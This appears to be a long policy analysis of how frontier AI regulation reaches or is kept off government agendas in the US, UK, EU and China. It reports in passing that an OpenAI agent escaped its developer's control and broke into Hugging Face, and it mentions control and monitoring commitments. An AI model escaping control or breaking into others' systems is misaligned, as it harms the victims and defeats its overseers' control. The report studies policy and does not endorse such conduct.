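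| Feature | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Could a frontier AI law share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | Teenagers whose classmates had made fake nude images of them campaigned for it | Partly: the July 2026 break-ins had named victims, but they were companies |
| Narrow scope | One kind of content and one main duty on platforms | Yes for incident reporting, hardly for licensing |
| Both parties | Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored it | Yes: the FRONTIER Act did |
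| White House support | Melania Trump campaigned for it | Possible for modest duties, unlikely for strong ones |

The first three features alone were not enough. The Senate had passed a version in December 2024, but the House let it expire. Negotiators had also put it in a government funding deal that month, but the deal collapsed when Trump and Elon Musk attacked it. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, had similar advantages and passed the Senate unanimously in July 2024, but the House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended.

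White House support is one plausible reason the TAKE IT DOWN Act succeeded the second time. Another is that the House had nearly two years to act from January 2025, compared with only a few weeks in December 2024. The DEFIANCE Act had five months in the House, which suggests time alone wasn't enough, though two bills are too few to be sure.

The act also required companies to do more of what they already did. Large platforms had staff and systems for removing content, and several technology companies supported the bill. Free-speech groups warned that platforms would delete lawful material to meet the deadline, but they persuaded few members to vote against a bill that helped victims. A frontier AI law would be in a similar position if it built on the safety frameworks that developers already publish and had some of those developers' support.

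Winning over the White House would probably mean tying the law to something the president already wants. Wiblin's proposal to protect models from theft by China is a natural candidate. But a law's purpose affects what it covers. A law against foreign theft, for example, wouldn't have required OpenAI to report that its own agent had broken into Hugging Face.

### Three routes to a signature

Besides a standalone bill or an addition to a must-pass bill, supporters can seek a *spending provision*, which gives an agency money or limits how the agency may spend it. Wiblin suggests using must-pass legislation to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office he expects to take on AI regulation. Funding can pay for model evaluators, but it can't by itself compel a company to admit them. It also usually lasts only a year. If Congress misses its deadline, it tends to extend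 the previous year's funding, which may include nothing for a new programme.

Budget reconciliation, a special procedure for tax and spending bills, needs only 51 senators, but its rules exclude provisions that aren't mainly about the budget. These rules can exclude even spending. In June 2026 Senate Republicans dropped security money linked to Trump's White House ballroom after the parliamentarian found it broke the rules, according to Atlanta Black Star's *'He'll Have Another Stroke'* (2026). A duty on AI developers would be much harder to fit within the rules, and the bill would still need Trump's signature. His budget director has said the White House isn't considering reconciliation for 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*.

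| Route | When it suits | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone bill | The measure is popular in both parties and the president will sign it | Leaders give it no floor time, one senator holds it up, or the president vetoes it |
| Addition to a must-pass bill | It has a link to the main bill and the relevant chairs accept it | Negotiators remove or weaken it at the last moment, or the whole package collapses |
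| Spending provision | An agency already has the legal power it needs but lacks staff | The money runs out, or the agency has staff but no power over companies |

Supporters can use more than one route for the same proposal. A standalone bill lets a committee test the text and record its support, as happened with the AI Overwatch Act, and negotiators can then attach a measure that members already know to a larger bill. For incident reporting, supporters could introduce a bill early in 2027, seek a committee vote by the summer, and in the autumn ask the defence negotiators to include it. They would also need money for the office that receives the reports, so they would have to approach the appropriations committees at the start of the year, without waiting for the reporting duty to pass.

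## How opponents keep proposals off the agenda

Opponents can block any of these routes, and doing so early usually takes less effort. Stopping a bill on the Senate floor normally takes 41 senators, whose votes are recorded, while keeping it in committee may take only the committee chair. If legislators never file a bill because they expect too much opposition, its opponents don't have to do anything, and there is no record of their influence.

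### Power over what gets raised

In the 1950s, researchers who wanted to know who ran an American city often looked at its major decisions and recorded who got their way. The political scientists Bachrach and Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this method misses people powerful enough to keep awkward questions from coming up.

*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) sets out the idea of *nondecision-making*, in which a community's values, procedures and balance of power stop a grievance from becoming an issue that anyone has to decide. For example, a legislator may worry about AI but never ask for a draft bill because she expects her colleagues to punish her for it. A committee chair who reads an AI bill and refuses to schedule it, by contrast, has decided not to act.

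For example, school administrators in one small town had serious complaints but kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled everything by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals. As a result, nobody had to refuse them.

One objection is that nobody can observe something that didn't happen. Bachrach and Baratz replied that a researcher can still observe the grievance and the rules and habits that suppress it. That still doesn't show why people keep quiet, because they also keep quiet about things they don't think matter much.

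In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed an air pollution law in 1949, but Gary, whose economy depended on a single company, US Steel, waited until 1962. The company had hardly campaigned against a law, and Crenson argued that its reputation for power was enough to keep the issue off the agenda. Other differences between the cities could also account for the delay, but the comparison at least shows that it needs explaining.

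Most opponents do more than rely on their reputation. In *Cultural Strategies of Agenda Denial* (1997), Roger Cobb and Marc Howard Ross arranged opponents' methods roughly by the resources they require. The least demanding is to deny that there is a problem, as President Trump did when he called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax". Opponents can also discredit the people raising the problem. A spokesman for Leading the Future, a campaign group that wants light regulation, warned against "extreme ideological gatekeepers", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

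Opponents can also co-opt their critics, for example by giving them seats on a study committee or promising to act later. Threats, such as lawsuits or the loss of funding, require the most resources and attract the most attention.

The list is more useful for recognising a tactic than for proving that someone is using it. A person who denies a problem may be right, and many of the 31 states that set up AI study committees presumably wanted to learn about AI. Supporters of a proposal who are offered a committee seat can ask whether the committee has a deadline and whether anyone must respond to its report.

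### What money and access can do

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the best-known large study of lobbying in Washington, found that defending existing policy was a large advantage, whereas the side with more money won only slightly more often than the other. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues asked a sample of lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently, then followed the resulting 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, using public records and more than 300 interviews. On about 60 per cent of the issues, policy had not changed after four years.

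One reason for the weak link between money and winning is that rich and poor groups often lobby on the same side. Another is that existing policy already reflects earlier victories by powerful groups, so they may only need to defend it. Money could also have more influence than the link suggests if companies spend most when they are in danger of losing. The team also chose its issues from those lobbyists were working on, so its sample left out any issue that opponents had kept off the agenda completely.

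The advantage of the status quo helps explain the fight over state AI laws. While states had few such laws, companies that disliked regulation only had to prevent change. Once Colorado, California and other states had passed them, those companies had to find the votes in Congress to override them.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined a much larger set of cases, 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed federal policy changes. For each proposal, they estimated support among middle-income people and people at the 90th income percentile, recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years. When they put all three influences in one model, middle-income opinion had almost no effect of its own, while affluent opinion and interest groups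 had substantial effects. Even so, the government adopted only about 45 per cent of the changes that four in five affluent people supported.

Critics reanalysed the same data. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the middle-income and affluent groups agreed on about 90 per cent of the questions. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent, or roughly 98 wins against 87. A gap that small could easily be chance. Omar Bashir (2015) argued from simulations that the original model was likely to understate the middle's influence.

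Gilens and Page's partial answer was that people who get what they want only because the rich also want it have no influence of their own. The two groups disagree too rarely for the data to settle how often that happens. Pollsters also tend to ask about proposals already in the news, so this study misses the power to keep proposals off the agenda, for much the same reason as the lobbying study.

In Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's experiment, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for a meeting about a bill. Everyone due to attend had donated to campaigns, but the researchers chose at random which offices would learn this. The group met the member of Congress or the chief of staff at 12.5 per cent of the offices that expected donors, compared with 2.4 per cent of those that expected ordinary constituents.

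Random assignment makes this strong evidence that being known as a donor helps people meet senior officials. The size of the effect is uncertain because the two percentages represent only about eight meetings and about three. The experiment also didn't test whether a meeting changes what a member does. Access probably matters more early in the process than late, because a member can't sponsor an idea that nobody senior in the office has heard of.

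### The campaign to override state AI laws

A *venue* is a body with authority to decide on a proposal, such as a legislature, agency or court. Opponents who keep losing in one venue can try to take away its authority over the issue. *Preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law, could do this to all 50 state legislatures at once.

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which House Republicans put in their 2025 budget bill. To fit the rules of budget reconciliation, the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. In Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, law professor Gabriel Weil calls the new funding a "fig leaf". Senator Ed Markey noticed that the revised bill still contained the original moratorium.

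People who rarely agree opposed the proposal. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative, and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren both attacked it, as did 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans. Anthropic also lobbied against it, which reportedly annoyed the White House. The Republican senator Marsha Blackburn was instrumental in stopping it, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

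The Senate rejected the moratorium 99–1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose.

Supporters then tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again. Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, on the main objection: "you can't preempt something with nothing". Supporters were asking Congress to remove state rules without offering federal ones.

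On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration's main argument was competition with China. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order can't block states. Although the order could not repeal state laws, the threat of lawsuits and lost funding could discourage states from passing new ones.

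The administration was slow to carry out the order. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but National Law Review reported in the spring that Commerce had not finished its list, which was due within 90 days. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had also not produced the policy statement the order called for. On 1 July, the FTC asked for comments on a draft, under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted.

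The White House also went back to Congress, publishing a framework in March that combined preemption with popular aims, such as protecting children and holding down electricity prices. House Republican leaders and the administration considered adding preemption to a package of child safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*. The Great American AI Act then proposed federal rules in exchange for a three-year limit on state rules. Congress had passed none of these by the end of November.

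Colorado is the most likely example of a state that gave way. Its 2024 AI act was the broadest in the country, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both backed lawsuits against it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement. The privacy group EPIC complained that the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But Colorado's politicians had argued about weakening the act ever since they passed it, so the lawsuits may have sped up a change that was already likely.

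### Did the pressure deter other states?

Twenty-nine states had enacted AI laws in 2026 by 1 July, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025. Babwah Brennen of NYU thinks federal pressure may have reduced the number, but cautions that the states without new laws don't look obviously different from the others. AI laws had passed in 61 per cent of the states that Republicans fully control and 69 per cent of those that Democrats fully control. The gap would probably be larger if the president's wishes had been decisive.

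The threat to broadband money doesn't explain much either. States without new laws had more at stake, an average of $921 million compared with $742 million in states with them. But California accounts for about half of that gap, and observers expected it to pass AI laws later in the year.

The legislative calendar could also explain part of the fall. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, and all four enacted AI laws in the first half of 2025, so they could account for four of the ten missing states. The states that did act in 2026 averaged 3.8 AI laws each, up from 3.1.

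The pressure may have had more effect on what the laws contain. Trump's order exempted state laws on child safety and data centres, and states passed many laws on both. Fourteen states, eight of them Republican, enacted rules for companion chatbots. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination almost disappeared. Connecticut copied only the whistleblower protections from the frontier AI laws of California and New York. Babwah Brennen notes that chatbots and data centres would have attracted attention anyway, so the order may have had little to do with the shift.

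None of these figures would reveal bills that legislators decided not to write. Withdrawn bills would be better evidence of deterrence. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, withdrew a bill in 2026 that would have made AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents, and he plans to bring it back. Legislators withdraw bills for many reasons, but interviews with their sponsors would reveal more about deterrence than another count of laws.

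### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy in the midterms. The spending and results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the policy positions come from Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

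| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and other safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
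| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Race against Alex Bores in New York | About $8 million to defeat him | About $15 million to elect him |

Stan gives a lower total of $79 million, but that covers only House and Senate seats. Anthropic's contribution is also hard to measure. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action, the network's fundraising organisation, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

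The win counts are poor evidence of whether the money worked, because Leading the Future spent mostly on seats that were safe in the general election, and its candidates would generally have won without it. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. Leading the Future's allies did take a large risk in South Carolina's Senate race, where they spent $4.8 million and lost.

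Money spent on a safe seat can still buy goodwill, and Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that donors get meetings. Both are worth more to a group that wants to stop legislation, because it needs far fewer allies than a group trying to get a bill through two chambers and past a president. But goodwill doesn't guarantee agreement. A super PAC in the network spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

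Bores's defeat shows how hard it is to judge an electoral threat. He had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and both networks made his Democratic primary in June their biggest fight. He lost to Micah Lasher by 39 per cent to 35, although his supporters outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat didn't go to an opponent of regulation.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, believes the spending was meant to scare other lawmakers away from AI safety, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The network has had setbacks. Brockman dropped a second $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff protested, and the network's only named Democratic donor left. Voters also elected Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architects of state AI laws in California and Colorado, to the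 House. Their wins don't show how many other politicians were deterred, which nobody has counted.

Most of Leading the Future's ads didn't mention AI. The group copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 method of talking about whatever voters in a district care about. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes one ad that told Republicans that Trump trusted the candidate. This is a sort of agenda control, because politicians learn who paid for the ads while voters never hear the argument about AI. It also makes a candidate's victory poor evidence of support for the donors' policy.

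Companies also spent heavily on state elections, where the same money has more effect. Meta put $65 million into groups backing AI-friendly state politicians, apparently because it feared a patchwork of state rules, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. Johnson and Kimelman (2026) calculated in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that tech interests supplied at least 20 per cent of contributions to outside groups active in California legislative races.

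Some donors gave much more outside these networks. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million in total, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler. The two donors may have wanted many things besides light AI regulation, so it would be wrong to count all of this money as spending on AI policy.

### Companies that ask for regulation

Some AI companies have supported regulation. OpenAI wants the federal government alone to regulate AI, although it supported the Illinois act. Anthropic backed state laws in California and New York, and in 2026 it gave members of Congress a draft bill of its own.

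Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) outlines the draft bill and the framework behind it. The framework would cover only companies that develop very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The bill would require them to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Registered outside evaluators would regularly review each company and its models, and would have 72 hours to report certain imminent dangers.

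Under the bill, the government could stop a model only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

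A sceptic would say that Anthropic supports rules it finds tolerable in order to avoid stricter ones. The narrow stopping power and the limits on state law are both consistent with that view. The related charge that big companies want regulation to burden small rivals fits less well, because the thresholds would exempt those rivals. Anthropic's opposition to the 2025 moratorium also strained its relations with the White House. This is some evidence against the sceptic's view, because a company that only wanted less regulation would have stayed quiet.

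Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that a president who sends Congress only the bills it will like has no power over Congress, however many of them pass. Similarly, passage of Anthropic's bill wouldn't prove that the company controls Congress. A company's endorsement of a law also doesn't prove that the law will change what the company does. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* infers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the Illinois act that the companies don't expect it to be onerous.

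A bill's clauses are easier to judge than its author's motives. A legislator can ask which clauses would make the company do something it doesn't already do, and which would stop the government from doing something it otherwise could. In Anthropic's draft, compulsory outside evaluation of models goes further than the Illinois audit. But the government's stopping power might not have covered the agent that broke into Hugging Face, because even though the agent had escaped its developer's control, the government would have had to show that far greater harm was coming.

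### The opponents' own reasons

Whatever their motives, opponents of state AI laws give reasons that deserve an answer. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate in which Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, gave several of them. He argued that states may define AI products differently, which leaves companies unsure what the law requires. Compliance costs fall hardest on small businesses, and some services might leave a state rather than pay them. Some rules also conflict, such as online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the information they can keep to do so.

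These objections are stronger against broad laws than against frontier AI laws. Colorado's original act affected many businesses that merely use AI, some of which would have struggled with the cost. The frontier laws cover only the largest developers, which can afford lawyers. The Illinois act also repeats the transparency requirements of California and New York, so a company can reuse much of its compliance work. That could change if more states add their own requirements.

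Opponents argue that regulation slows American companies while Chinese ones catch up. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that 50 different state regimes could "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race". This argument is more convincing for rules that cause longer delays. Publishing a safety plan probably delays a model very little, but waiting months for a licence could matter. The administration forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for a time, so it evidently accepts that some risks justify a delay.

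The two sides of the December debate were closer than their slogans implied. Schruers said that companies needed one consistent standard and that preemption "for its own sake" wasn't the aim. Alan Butler of EPIC would accept a national standard if Congress matched the strongest state protections. Fiefia would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states, and catastrophic risks to the federal government.

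Butler's offer is a way to test whether a company objects to inconsistency between states' rules or to their strictness. A national law as strict as the strictest state's would remove most of the inconsistency, so a company that still opposed it would be objecting to the strictness, which is a legitimate position.

### Did blocking federal law strengthen state law?

Transformer argued in May 2026 that the campaign against federal regulation had backfired. While Congress did nothing, states kept passing stronger laws, and each one increased what opponents would have to concede in a federal deal. Scott Wisor, whose group helped shape the Illinois bill, said that safety advocates "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books". Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, thinks preempting state laws gets harder the longer Congress waits.

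The offers to supporters of regulation improved. In 2025 they would have lost state laws for ten years and gained no federal safety rules. The June 2026 draft reduced the ten years to three and included audits every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Trahan's November revision would leave stronger state laws in place.

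But state laws were not the only change. Mythos, the July break-ins and the Democratic victory all strengthened the case for regulation or the position of its supporters. The audits in the June draft are also ambiguous evidence. The draft appeared eight days after the Illinois bill passed, which fits Transformer's argument, but its sponsors had been negotiating for months and may have already decided to include audits.

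The claim also assumes that opponents turned down a better deal, and it isn't clear that one was available. A weak federal law that overrode state laws might have served them better in 2025, since it could have prevented the Illinois audit requirement. But Congress might not have passed it, because many senators who rejected the moratorium wanted to protect state powers.

Not all states became stricter. Colorado weakened its act, and by July 2026 Illinois was the only state close to enacting a full frontier AI law that year. The backfire argument is therefore fairly convincing for frontier AI, where a few states raised the standard, but unconvincing for AI regulation in general.

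Opponents may also have valued the delay itself. In early December 2026, a year and a half after the Senate rejected the moratorium, frontier developers still had no binding federal safety law. A company that expected to make most of its progress in that time could consider the campaign a success, even if the law that eventually passes is stricter than the one it could have had in 2025.

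## Choosing another government or agency

Bodies other than Congress can also put duties on AI developers. *Venue shopping* means taking a proposal that one body has blocked to another with different rules or a different audience. Baumgartner and Jones describe an American example in *Agendas and Instability*. In the 1950s, one federal agency and one congressional committee, both keen on nuclear power, made most of the important decisions about it. Opponents could get little from either, so they took their case to courts, licensing hearings and state regulators. By the late 1970s, the industry's supporters had lost control of nuclear policy.

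In *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change* (2003), Sarah Pralle studied Canadian forest campaigners and argued that a group's choice of venue depends on its beliefs, resources and past experience, as well as on its chances of success there. An organisation whose staff all know Congress may keep lobbying Congress even when it would have a better chance elsewhere.

Another government or agency also filters proposals, often at a different stage. Skill at getting bills through congressional committees is of limited use in London or Brussels, where the hard part is persuading the executive to propose a bill.

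### Britain: a place in the government's programme

The British government controls most of Parliament's time, and ministers introduce almost all legislation. Most of the filtering therefore happens before Parliament sees a bill, when the cabinet chooses what to include in the King's Speech that opens each session. The Institute for Government (2026), a London think tank, counted 37 bills in the list that came with the May 2026 speech, including seven carried over from the previous session and three drafts. Members who aren't ministers can introduce *private members' bills*, which are much less likely to become law.

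| Type of bill | Period | Became law |
|---|---|---|
| Government bills that reached the Lords | 1997–98 session | 49 of 50 (98%) |
| Government bills, session unfinished | 2022–23 session, to July 2023 | 34 of 56 (61%) |
| Private members' bills | 2010–24 | 110 of 2,516 (4.4%) |
| Private members' bills | 2019–21 session | 7 of 192 (3.6%) |

The first row, from the House of Lords (1999), is old and leaves out any government bill that failed in the Commons before reaching the Lords. There can't have been many, because according to Parallel Parliament's *Ballot Bills (PMBs) of the 2021-22 Session*, every government bill since 1986 has passed its second reading (the debate on a bill's principle). The Hansard Society (2023) made the count in the second row partway through a session that had fallen badly behind schedule, so some of the other 22 bills could still have passed.

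The last row comes from PoliticsHome, and the 2010–24 figures come from the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*, which also explains why so many fail. The Commons normally sets aside only 13 Fridays a session for them. An opponent can block a bill by talking until time runs out, and ending the speech requires the votes of 100 MPs, which is more than usually attend on a Friday. Only about a quarter of the bills introduced between 2010 and 2024 had a second reading debate scheduled. Of those that passed second reading and got a date in committee, more than half became law.

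Three quarters of the successful bills came from MPs who had won one of 20 places in a lottery. Some of these were "handout bills", which a government department writes and gives to a lottery winner. The 4.4 per cent rate therefore overstates the chances of a bill that ministers don't want. Ministers can also stop a bill that needs public money by declining to move the necessary resolution.

### Labour's promised AI bill

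One way for a proposal to enter a government's programme is through a party's election manifesto. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), Robert Thomson, Terry Royed, Elin Naurin and colleagues checked more than 20,000 promises from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that governed alone kept the most, and in Britain governing parties at least partly fulfilled more than 80 per cent of their pledges. Parties in coalitions generally kept fewer, but they did better when they held the post of prime minister or when a coalition partner had made a similar promise.

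These rates don't show that getting a pledge into a manifesto causes a government to act, because parties tend to promise what they already intend to do. The count also treats partial fulfilment as success and includes pledges that take little effort. Even so, a promise from a party about to govern alone is a much better sign of government action than a private member's bill.

Labour won a large majority in July 2024 after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The first King's Speech weakened this to a promise to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Observers then expected a draft bill by the end of 2024 and a consultation in late 2025, but neither had appeared by March 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *The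 upcoming King's Speech* (2026). The King's Speech in May contained no dedicated AI bill, according to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026). Andy Burnham, who has since replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, has not revived the plan.

Lack of public support doesn't explain the delay. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* cites a YouGov poll in which 96 per cent wanted audits of powerful AI systems. No one voted the bill down, either. If civil servants did write the expected draft in 2024, the proposal may have received serious consideration in private. A cabinet that filters proposals leaves much less of a public record than Congress and the American states, which publish bill histories.

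In early December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said one reason not to legislate for independent tests of AI models was that Britain might lose access to those built in the United States, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. The worry is reasonable for a mid-sized market with few frontier developers of its own, but avoiding regulation doesn't guarantee access. British users lost Fable 5 in June when Washington barred foreign nationals from using it, even though Parliament hadn't passed anything.

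Some of the bill's substance may instead become law through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider using that bill and the rules around it to deal with AI incidents, near misses and systems that escape human control, though they have not yet committed to doing so. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* commits the government to passing the cybersecurity bill, so a clause on incident reporting would be far more likely to become law there than in a private member's bill.

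ControlAI, a non-profit campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, drafted a private member's bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill would ban any AI system able to cause serious damage to national security because it can override or evade the authorities. Its second reading was due on 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* rated its chances as poor because the government didn't back it. The bill may still help its supporters, since MPs often use such bills to press ministers to act.

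### The European Union: one body proposes

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a near monopoly on proposing EU laws. The European Parliament, national governments or a million people signing a petition can ask it for a proposal, but it can decline. Once it proposes a law, the Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, can each amend the text, and both must approve it.

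The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with no specific rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, supporters of such rules didn't need a new proposal, because the Parliament and the Council could add them to the one already in progress. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy pushed for self-regulation instead, but the deal that negotiators reached in December kept binding duties.

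The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, more than three years after the Commission proposed it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU's rules cover more models and a wider set of harms than any American state law. The EU also uses a lower size threshold and can designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. But the act doesn't require outside evaluation of models, so a supporter of compulsory audits would not have got them by taking the proposal to the EU.

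The Commission's monopoly on proposing laws also covers changes to existing ones. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, which were due to start in August 2026. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to postpone them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules. Companies that disliked the start date therefore needed the Commission to propose a change, just as supporters of the law had needed it to propose the act in 2021. The rules for general-purpose models stayed in place.

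The Commission can also withdraw a proposal before the other two bodies agree on it, so anyone who persuades it to make a proposal has to keep its support until then. In 2022 it proposed a directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. In February 2025 it announced that it would drop the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### China: plans from above, trials below

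China's leaders filter laws through official legislative plans. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, but its 2025 plan mentioned AI legislation only in general terms. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). This statement is strong evidence that AI law is on the governmental agenda, but weaker evidence that it is on the decision agenda, because the planning agency doesn't pass laws and China had already listed a draft twice without enacting one.

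Chinese agencies regulate AI without waiting for a general law. The internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023. It and six other agencies issued the final rules in July, and these took effect in August. The final rules were looser than the draft and exempted systems that companies don't offer to the public. A proposal can therefore move very fast within the state if it suits an agency's existing powers.

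The Chinese government also tries policies out locally before adopting them nationally. Shanghai and Shenzhen, for example, both passed regulations to promote the AI industry in 2022. *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), by Shaoda Wang and David Yang, examined more than 600 policy trials since 1980 and found serious flaws in how they tested a policy's merit. Over 80 per cent took place in areas richer than average, and local politicians put in extra money and effort to make them succeed. The central government didn't fully allow for either when it judged the results, so it tended to overestimate how well a policy would work elsewhere.

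People outside the leadership have fewer ways to raise a problem. Herweg and colleagues expect people in autocracies who want attention for a problem to address the leader directly, because censorship makes a public campaign difficult. They also predict that officials will report problems more readily when an earlier government policy didn't cause them. By that reasoning, a Chinese official could more safely warn about dangerous behaviour in a new model than complain that the 2023 rules had failed. These hypotheses come from theory, and Herweg and colleagues did not test them on AI.

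### The White House: the June order

A US president can act without a vote in Congress, but proposals also get weaker inside the executive branch. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett described a process in which developers would release powerful models only "after they've been proven safe". Trump then pulled a version of the executive order over concerns about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

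The order he signed on 2 June is milder than the rejected draft, which would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order allows up to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Giving the government early access is also voluntary, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

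The order's instructions to agencies are firmer. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and to decide which models count as "covered". Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), calls the order this administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release.

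The administration moved quickly. By mid-July it had opened Gold Eagle, a Treasury-led clearinghouse that helps agencies and companies fix software flaws that AI discovers. Lau and colleagues report that by 27 July, 55 days after the signing, the White House had sent draft safety standards to the leading AI companies for comment. The public still couldn't read the drafts at the end of the month, whereas an ordinary rulemaking would have let critics comment too.

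### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes a two-page document with four commitments:

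1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and that stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

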